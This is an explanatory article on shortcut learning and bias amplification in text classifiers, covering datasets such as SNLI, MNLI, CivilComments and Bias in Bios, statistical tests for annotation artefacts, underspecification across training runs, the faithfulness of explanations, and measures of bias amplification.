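# Shortcut learning and bias amplification in opaque text classifiers

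## What text classifiers, shortcuts and explanations are

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters, systems that flag abusive comments on news sites, and some of the tools that sort online profiles for recruiters. Most current classifiers start from a language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Developers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task, as researchers usually do with BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Or they may give a large language model a prompt, a written instruction that describes the task and the permitted labels.

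Classifiers often reach high accuracy through shortcut learning, which means relying on cues that happen to accompany the right label in the training data, such as a negation word or the name of a social group. A related problem is bias amplification, in which the link between a group and a label is stronger in a model's predictions than in its training data. Neither problem shows up in an ordinary accuracy score.

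### Training and testing

Training begins with texts that people have already labelled. For each text the model outputs a probability for every label, and a loss function turns the gap between those probabilities and the correct label into a single number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the average loss falls. For N texts x₁ … x_N with labels y₁ … y_N, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

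(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f_θ is the classifier and ℓ the loss. Nothing in this formula refers to the reason why a label is correct. Two decision rules that give the same probabilities on the training texts have the same loss, whatever features of the text they depend on.

Developers test a trained classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the labelled data that they set aside before training. This detects a model that has merely memorised its examples, but few other problems, because the held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts and have the same peculiarities.

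Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy example from image recognition. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules would have worked on new pictures with the original layout: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People would choose shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule over the other two.

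*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between a task's description in words, such as "decide whether one sentence follows from another", and its stand-in, the particular collection of inputs and answers in a dataset. Held-out accuracy measures success on the stand-in.

### Three tasks

Much of the evidence on shortcuts and bias in text comes from three tasks.

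In natural language inference, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. If the premise is "A man is repairing a bicycle outside a shop", the hypothesis "Someone is fixing a bicycle" is an entailment, "Nobody is outside the shop" is a contradiction, and "The man owns the shop" is neutral.

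The two main datasets are SNLI and MNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI. Paid crowd workers read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres are in the training set, so that researchers could test a model both on familiar genres (the "matched" test) and on new ones ("mismatched"). The mismatched test is harder to pass by topic or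 style alone. But workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions, so their writing habits are likely to appear in both tests.

Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. For example, "Only an idiot could have written this article" is toxic, while "My brother is gay and teaches maths at our school" is not. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main dataset here, CivilComments, which has nearly 2 million comments. Annotators also marked which identity groups are mentioned in 450,000 of them. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from English-language news sites. Up to ten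 people rated most comments, and the original label is the share of raters who found the comment toxic. A yes-or-no label made from that share records a majority opinion, as do the labels of the test pairs in SNLI and MNLI, which each needed the votes of at least three of five annotators.

The third task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography. Given "She trained in Leeds and runs an asthma clinic for children", the correct answer might be physician, but a classifier that relies on "she" might answer nurse. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the *Bias in Bios* dataset from a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, used the title as the label, and gave the classifier only the text after that first sentence. The dataset contains 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors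 to 1,406 rappers. English biographies usually refer to their subject in the third person, so the researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a simplification.

### Spurious correlations, artefacts and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this more precisely by dividing input features into those that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way and those that are not. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, even a perfect one. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. In occupation prediction, "she" is irrelevant, so its correlation with "nurse" is spurious. If the task were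 to guess the person's gender from the biography, "she" would be relevant.

Some spurious correlations come from the world. Most nurses are women, for example, and an accurate sample of biographies will reflect that. Others come from how the data was collected. An annotation artefact is a spurious correlation created by the writing or labelling of a dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and traced such patterns to the habits of crowd workers. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can add "not" or "nobody", and one who needs a sentence that might be true can add a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". The workers' instructions probably contributed too. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a model answer for an entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical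 of entailments in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues stress that these patterns don't make any single example wrong. The problem is in the distribution of the examples, so checking labels one at a time will not find it.

A shortcut is a decision rule a model has learned that works on data like its training data but fails when the spurious correlation no longer holds. This general formulation comes from Geirhos and colleagues. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the wider literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably. The distinction is useful because a spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, and a model trained on that dataset may not learn the corresponding shortcut.

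### Correlation, use and harm

A complaint about a biased classifier may contain three claims that each need their own evidence: that the data contain a correlation, that the model uses it, and that this use harms someone.

Counting is enough to establish a correlation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and contradiction in MNLI, which means the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word is present as when it is absent. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59 per cent of the pairs with it are.

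To show that a classifier uses a feature, someone has to change the model's input and see how its predictions respond. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model edit texts to remove a suspect feature while keeping the correct label the same, and had a second model check the edits. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten features that correlated with labels in MNLI, BERT relied on nine. RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same pairs, relied on six, and cues for contradiction that changed BERT's predictions did not change RoBERTa's. Word counts in the training data were the same for both models, so counting could not have revealed this difference. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found no feature in use. The method depends on a language model to judge whether an edit has kept the meaning intact.

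Researchers who study "bias" have often not specified who is harmed or how. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on the subject for *Language (Technology) is Power*. They distinguished allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or fails to recognise it. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

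A model can link a group's name with something bad without performing worse for that group. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a classifier sorts messages by sentiment for a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Southerners use "northern" as a term of complaint and northerners never use the word, so the classifier learns that "northern" is negative. Removing that association does not improve its accuracy on messages by northerners, and makes it less accurate on messages by southerners. Cabello and colleagues also tested widely used language models and found no correlation between standard measures of such associations and standard measures of how evenly a model performs across groups.

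Their example works because northerners use the word for their group in much the same way as other people do. But if gay commenters mention being gay more often than other people do, a toxicity classifier that penalises the word will remove more of their harmless comments. Whether they mention it more often has to be checked for each site. Unequal performance can also arise without a spurious correlation. Cabello and colleagues give the example of dyslexic writers, whose spelling varies more than other people's. A model may therefore handle their texts worse even when the training data represent them in proportion to their numbers.

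The word "bias" has two senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can mean a systematic shift in decisions. Borkan and colleagues use it in roughly this sense when they measure how far the identity content of a comment skews a classifier's scores, and they note that not every such difference is harmful. Bias can also mean unfairness, which a measurement alone cannot establish without a reason why the shift wrongs the people it affects. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the label "racial bias" is ambiguous in another way, since some papers apply it to the treatment of texts about Black people and others to the treatment of texts by them.

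### Opacity and explanations

An auditor could tell whether some classifiers use a particular word by reading the model. One of the classifiers in *Bias in Bios* was a logistic regression over the words of the biography, with one weight per word for each occupation. Anyone with the model file can look up the weight that ties "she" to "nurse". BERT has no such weight. It has over a hundred million parameters, and the effect of a word depends on all the words around it.

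A classifier is opaque when nobody can read its decision rule from its parameters, or when outsiders cannot see the parameters at all. Disclosing the parameters would fix only the second problem. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* also distinguishes these two forms of opacity and adds a third, which comes from the public's lack of technical training.

An auditor of an opaque model may turn to explanations of its predictions. Word scores, known as attribution or salience, rate how much each input word contributed to the prediction, and software usually displays them as highlights. Another method lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. A large language model can also write out its reasoning. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can look for internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond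 to something recognisable, such as the gender of the person in the text.

Any of these explanations can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a classifier marks "My gay neighbour is an idiot" as toxic because of the word "gay". An explanation that highlights "idiot" is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the shortcut from an auditor. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this combination may be worse than any other.

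Human approval therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful. People who need an explanation do not already know how the model works, so they can only rate the explanation's plausibility. Evidence that explanations help users make better decisions does not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it reached its answers. The concern is greater for written reasoning because fluent text is persuasive. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has put too much weight on plausible explanations, and that most evaluations of models' self-explanations measure plausibility.

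Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and even kinds of input. To be faithful enough for an audit, an explanation has to reveal a classifier's reliance on a word such as "she" or "gay" often enough to be useful.

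## Why training on labelled text produces shortcuts

Training lowers a model's average loss, and any feature that correlates with a label can help. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, but 60 per cent of those containing "amazing" are. A model that ignores the text does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693 per review under the usual logarithmic loss. If the model outputs 0.6 for "positive" whenever "amazing" appears, its average loss on those reviews falls to 0.673. The word "Tuesday" or a stray formatting code would lower the loss on the reviews containing it by the same amount if 60 per cent of them were positive.

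### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, because meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" can follow "not", or be sarcastic, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. If xᵢ records whether word i is present, p(y | xᵢ) must be the same for every label y, which means 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation between a word and a label, but argue that a dataset meant to test understanding has to remove it.

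Real datasets do not meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues describe the cause as a kind of rejection sampling. A person draws an example from an ideal distribution in which the condition holds. If the example contains word i and has label 0, the person discards it with probability rᵢ and draws again. All the examples that combine the word with label 1 survive, but only a fraction 1 − rᵢ of those that combine it with label 0. Among the surviving examples with the word, the share with label 1 is therefore

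(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − rᵢ)/2) = 1/(2 − rᵢ).

When rᵢ = 0, 50 per cent of the examples containing the word have label 1. When rᵢ = 1/3, the share is 60 per cent, and when rᵢ = 1, the word never appears with label 0. This model approximates the outcome of many different biases, from instructions that suggest particular words to workers to the habits of whoever wrote the source texts. It isn't meant to describe anyone's psychology.

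Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the observed share settles at 1/(2 − rᵢ) and not at 1/2. More data does make the deviation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure it with the statistic

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of examples containing the word, p the share of them with a given label, and p₀ the share expected if the word carried no information. With p₀ = 0.5, a word whose examples have one label 60 per cent of the time gives z = 2 at n = 100 and z = 4 at n = 400. The lean towards the label is the same in both cases, but chance is a much less likely explanation in the larger sample. Because SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, the researchers set a strict threshold, which works out at roughly z = 5. A word with a 60 per cent share and p₀ = 0.5 would cross it at about 625 examples. As expected, they found far fewer detectable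 artefacts in a random 24 per cent of SNLI than in the whole dataset.

A common word that leans slightly toward one label can score as high as a rarer word that leans strongly. A word that appears in 40,000 examples, 51 per cent of them with the same label, also has z = 4. Using either word lowers the training loss, summed over the examples that contain it, by about 8, or roughly z²/2. In SNLI, the high-scoring words include some as ordinary as "for" and "to".

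To test whether models learn to associate such words with labels, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a fine-tuned relative of BERT. The model gave each label a higher probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The gap was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The gap was only 2.2 points for a different model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

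Hiring more annotators would dilute habits that vary from person to person, but it would do little about habits that annotators share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

### Informative words and invariant labels

If "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews, they are equally spurious under the competency condition. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the two words differ in two ways. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Also, replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

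The second difference concerns intervention. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the correct label. Eisenstein thinks the correlations most worth removing are those between a label and a feature to which it is invariant. He works this out for reviews that consist of a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective.

| Part of the review | When it is informative about sentiment | Can changing it change the correct label? |
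|---|---|---|
| "the pizza" | Reviewers like pizza more than other food | No |
| "was" or "wasn't" | Negation is more common in one kind of review | Yes |
| "delicious" | Positive adjectives are more common in one kind of review | Yes |

Negation would have to occur in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones for none of the three parts to be informative. If only a tenth of each kind use it, nine out of ten reviews containing "delicious" are positive, without any carelessness by annotators. Eisenstein concludes that uninformative words will be extremely rare in realistic text, and that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators too much. Even if "delicious" appeared equally often in both kinds of review, the label would not be invariant, because swapping the word for "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment.

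The z-statistic needs only labelled data and flags "pizza" even if nobody suspected it, but it also flags "amazing" and provides no way to separate the two. Invariance separates them, but it requires knowing which changes leave the correct label the same, and word counts don't show this. Neither view distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious", since changing either word can reverse the label. This is a problem because the link between negation and contradiction was one of the findings that drew researchers to the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) responds by separating features that are irrelevant to the label from features that affect it but don't determine it alone. Negation belongs to the second group, so a model that ignored "not" would often be wrong.

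Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Gardner and colleagues want datasets that test understanding, and for that purpose the word "amazing" alone reveals too much about the label. For an audit of bias, invariance is the more useful standard. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in "My brother is gay and teaches maths at our school" leaves the comment harmless, so a toxicity classifier's decision should not change. A z-test on the training comments would probably flag "idiot" as well as "gay". But a feature that passes Eisenstein's test can still support a bad rule. "Amazing" legitimately affects sentiment, but a model that marks every review containing it as positive will fail where people often write "not amazing".

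### Why a model may rely on the weaker cue

How much a model relies on a cue depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where a model does not rely most on the best predictor available. When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label is entailment in about 90 per cent of the training pairs, so word overlap is a good but imperfect cue. BERT's internal representations also encode who did what to whom, and a simple classifier can recover this information with over 90 per cent accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer".

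Hermann and colleagues explain such cases by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They generated artificial training sets of 3,200 examples, each built from two hidden numbers. The sign of one number, the core feature, gave the correct label 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the other, the shortcut feature, did so no more often. They made each input by multiplying each number by an amplification factor, placing it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and adding the two results. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

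Hermann and colleagues then tested the trained networks on 900 points covering the range of both numbers. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier might make some use of the shortcut, so they measured how far each network's reliance on it exceeded that classifier's. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied too heavily on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the worse predictor. For example, networks relied too heavily on a shortcut that was correct 85 per cent of the time and amplified 64 times as strongly as the core feature, and this excess grew as the researchers added layers.

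Networks with only linear units showed much less of this tendency. In a mathematical analysis of networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks are not biased towards available features. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, rely more on whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and distance between the averages of the two classes, so they can rely more on a less predictive feature if it is amplified enough. The analysis assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations.

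None of these experiments used text. Hermann and colleagues could vary availability in images by changing an object's size, but size has no obvious equivalent in a sentence, and the theory does not predict whether BERT can extract "not" more easily than the subject of a verb. Measuring availability separately from predictivity can also be difficult. In image experiments, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label. The measure also failed to detect a second shortcut, which the model learned more slowly than the first.

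Lovering and colleagues tested a similar idea on text. To estimate how hard a feature is to extract, they calculated the number of bits needed to transmit its value for each example to someone who already has the model's representations. Each of their 20 datasets of template-generated sentences had a target feature that always determined the label and a spurious feature that usually accompanied the target. In one, the task was to recognise grammatical sentences, the target was agreement between verb and subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. They varied the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the target, from none to half, and recorded the smallest share at which a model classified almost everything correctly.

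The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer such examples the models needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the target was easier to extract, models learned the right rule even if both features always occurred together in training. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal, because they did not change a feature's extractability and measure the effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

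Models also tend to learn easily extracted cues early. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) studied a Chinese dataset in which the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same. It called a word biased if the word occurred at least three times and at least 80 per cent of its examples had the same label. Such words appeared in 41 per cent of the training examples. In all three models tested, the loss fell faster on these examples than on the rest. However, some of the biased words may have met this definition by chance, because a word that occurs three times, always with the same label, has a z of only 1.7 if the two labels are equally common.

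LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a cue learned early can hinder the learning of a harder one. Each input in their model is a string of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither entry predicts the label on its own, just as in a competency problem. The third entry, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly every example, and the rest are noise. A two-layer network trained in small steps on successive batches of examples learns the shortcut first, and its reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially.

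Once the shortcut works, most examples have a low loss and contribute little to further training. Under logarithmic loss, an example whose correct label already has a probability of 99 per cent produces a gradient at the model's output a fiftieth as large as one at 50 per cent. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that the network then fails to learn the real rule, even with about as much data as it would need without the shortcut. Its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero where it disagrees. The proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too, but doesn't forget the shortcut.

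Real datasets differ in how much a model can gain by learning more than the easy cues. Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, compared the loss of a classifier that saw only surface statistics, such as punctuation counts and word overlap, with the loss of one that read the whole text. The gap was about 0.4 larger for MNLI than for a dataset of duplicate questions from the website Quora, so a model has more to gain on MNLI from going beyond those particular cues.

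### Underspecification

Sometimes a shortcut fits the training data at least as well as the intended rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently on other data. Text is prone to this problem because two training examples rarely differ in only one word. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a dataset therefore contains little evidence of how often changing a word should change the label, and a learning algorithm that favours simple rules may produce one that is not sensitive enough to such changes.

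D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use a spurious cue. Their example of such a case is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected information that was not in the photographs, so ignoring them would have made the classifier less accurate. Retraining such a classifier should produce the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a model that follows the intended rule would score as well as one that uses the shortcut, and which one training produces can depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes details such as the model's initial parameters.

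In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was always between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, a difference that the ordinary scores did not reveal.

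D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in gender stereotypes. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on two tasks, rating how similar two sentences are and identifying whom a pronoun refers to. They then measured how closely each model's treatment of men and women in different occupations followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on the similarity task and from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task, and it was only weakly related to accuracy. So a model does not need strong gender associations to do these tasks well. A bias test also applies only to the model tested, and retraining on the same data may change the result.

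The same ambiguity can arise with larger language models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a small set of sums that fitted two rules equally well: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. On new sums where the rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3 per cent of the time and the second 34.7 per cent. When a sentence in each training example said which number mattered, accuracy was still only 54.2 per cent for the first number and 51.6 per cent for the second. Gao and colleagues then also penalised the model for producing the training answer after a sentence that named the wrong number. This raised accuracy to at least 96.3 per cent, even though the test questions contained no such sentences.

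The same method helped much less when the cue was informative in training. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues added a suggested diagnosis to some case descriptions in a medical dataset, and the suggestion was correct in 70 per cent of those training cases. An ordinarily fine-tuned model correctly diagnosed 65.8 per cent of test cases without a suggestion and 37.0 per cent with a misleading one. With their method, the figures were 68.2 and 45.2 per cent.

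## How bias amplification is defined, measured and caused

A classifier that uses a cue such as "she" may reproduce, weaken or strengthen the link between gender and occupation in its training data. The term "bias amplification" refers only to strengthening the link. To detect it, an auditor has to compare how often a label goes with a group in the training data and in the model's predictions on similar data.

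Suppose annotators marked 70 of 100 comments about group A as toxic, and 30 of 100 comments about group B. A classifier that flags 70 comments about A and 30 about B in a similar sample reproduces the difference without amplifying it, but it may flag some of the wrong comments. If it misses 15 toxic comments per group and flags 15 harmless ones instead, its accuracy is 70 per cent for both groups. But because only 30 comments about A are harmless, compared with 70 about B, it wrongly flags 50 per cent of the harmless comments about A and 21 per cent of those about B.

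*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by comparing its predictions for two racial groups at different cut-offs for "high risk". Amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off. But at all realistic cut-offs, the share of non-reoffenders classed as high risk differed widely between the two groups.

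Zero amplification does not prove that a model is fair. A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification because its predictions match the labels, but the labels themselves may be unfair. If annotators mark harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, a classifier can repeat their mistakes exactly without amplifying them. Unequal error rates, however, can cause amplification. De-Arteaga and colleagues found an example in *Bias in Bios*, where a classifier missed a larger share of female surgeons than of male surgeons.

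### The bias score

The standard measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of models that label photographs. In one dataset, imSitu, the model has to name the activity in a picture and who is performing it. If c(o,g) is the number of cases in which output o, such as "cooking", occurs with group g, the bias score is that group's share of all cases with the output:

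b(o,g) = c(o,g) / Σ_g′ c(o,g′).

Women were the cooks in about two thirds of the training pictures of cooking, so b(cooking, woman) was 0.66. In the trained model's predictions for new pictures, it was 0.84, an amplification of 0.18.

To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues take every pair of output and group whose training score b* is above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups. With two groups this means a share of more than half. They subtract b* from the score b̃ in the predictions, add up the differences and divide by the number of outputs |O|:

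(1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_{o: b*(o,g) > 1/|G|} [b̃(o,g) − b*(o,g)].

Across the 212 imSitu verbs studied, mean amplification was 0.050, rising to 0.072 for verbs with a training score over 0.7 for either gender. Men made up 88 per cent of the people "tuning" something in the training data but 100 per cent in the model's predictions, while their share of those "serving" fell from 40 to 12 per cent. Amplification varied a lot between verbs, and only 46 per cent of them showed any.

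The calculation requires a group for each prediction, but not correct labels for the new pictures, provided they resemble the training pictures. The imSitu model predicts gender itself, but a text classifier usually predicts only the label, so an auditor has to find the group another way, for example from the pronouns in a biography.

### Corrections to the measure

Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in this measure, including that it tracks only the group with the larger share of the labelled texts, so equivalent changes can receive very different scores. Suppose group 1 has 40 texts with a label and 10 without it, while group 2 has 10 with it and 40 without. If a model labels group 1 correctly but gives the label to no text in group 2, group 1's share of the labelled texts rises from 40/50 to 40/40, an amplification of 0.2. If a model instead labels group 2 correctly but gives the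 label to every text in group 1, the share rises from 40/50 to 50/60, an amplification of only 0.033. Both models change ten labels and strengthen the existing link between group 1 and the label.

The measure also does not account for the sizes of the groups. MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs labelled with the objects in them, has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, which is less than their share of the whole dataset, so ovens are associated with women. But because 56 per cent is more than half, the measure classes ovens as associated with men. A trained model lowered men's share by 10 percentage points. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the measure counted it as a reduction in bias.

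The measure also combines errors in predicting objects with errors in predicting gender. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70 per cent in the data to 83 per cent in the model's predictions because the model predicted "man" too often in pictures that contained keyboards. The same rise could have come from predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, but the model predicted them less often than it should have.

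Wang and Russakovsky's replacement, directional bias amplification, separates the two errors. For the influence of a group on the predicted label, it uses the difference

Δ = P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a),

where A is the group, T the true label and T̂ the predicted one. If the group and the label occur together more often than chance would produce, given how common each is, Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise the sign is reversed, so that a positive number always means a stronger link. The final score is the average over all groups and labels. Both models in the example with 40 and 10 texts now score 0.1. A second version of the formula fixes the true label and compares the predicted groups, but this is irrelevant to a text classifier that does not predict gender.

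Bias amplification scores can vary considerably between training runs, as D'Amour and colleagues found for gender stereotypes in BERT. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image model five times each, and the scores overlapped too much to show which kind amplified bias least. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, but 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers they checked had no error bars.

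Directional amplification still fails to detect bias amplification when the labelled data are balanced. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of a set of cooking pictures in which half the cooks are women, most of the women wear hairnets, most of the men don't, and the hairnets are unlabelled. A model may learn to associate hairnets with both cooking and women, and so connect cooking with women even though the labels do not. The directional score would be zero because the training labels contain no link for the model to strengthen, and with two groups of equal size, the excess of cooking predictions for women cancels the shortfall for men.

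Leakage, which other researchers proposed in 2019, avoids this problem by measuring how well a separate model, called an attacker, can guess the group. One attacker is given the true labels and another is given the classifier's predictions. If the attacker given the predictions guesses better, the predictions carry more information about the group than the labels do. The classifier's ordinary mistakes would distort this comparison, so the researchers first corrupt the true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the predictions. However, leakage has no direction, so it cannot separate the two kinds of error in the keyboard example.

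Tokas and colleagues combine the two ideas in Directional Predictability Amplification. To measure the influence of the group on the label, they train one attacker to guess the true label from the group and another to guess the predicted label from it. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are the attackers' scores for the dataset and the model, the amplification is

(Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D).

The result always lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum gives more weight to bias that a model adds to clean data. A rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. However, this advantage depends on how the attackers are scored. With plain accuracy, an attacker that guesses between two equally common labels is right half the time, so even an unbiased dataset scores 0.5.

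### How choosing the likelier label amplifies a bias

Amplification can arise without any flaw in training. Suppose 70 per cent of the training texts in a group have a certain label, and a model's only input is the group each text belongs to. The model minimises its average loss by giving the label a probability of 0.7 for every text in the group, which matches the data exactly. But most classifiers then output whichever label is more probable. Every text in the group therefore receives the label, whose share rises from 70 per cent in the training data to 100 per cent in the output.

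If 70 per cent of the texts in a group have a label and a classifier can't tell which ones, its most accurate choice is to give the label to all of them. It is then right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent if it labels a random 70 per cent of them. In a second group, where 30 per cent of the texts have the label, the most accurate choice is to give it to none of them. The classifier therefore widens the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 100.

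The amplification shrinks when the model has better evidence about the task. Suppose the rest of each text yields a score for how strongly it supports the label. Among texts with the label the scores follow a bell curve, and among texts without it they follow another of the same width, whose average is D standard deviations lower. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how often the most accurate possible classifier would then predict the label. If p is the true share of texts with the label, the predicted share is

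1 − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a group with p = 0.7, the formula gives these results:

| Separation D | Texts given the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (group only) | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 70% |
| 1 | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 71% | 94% |

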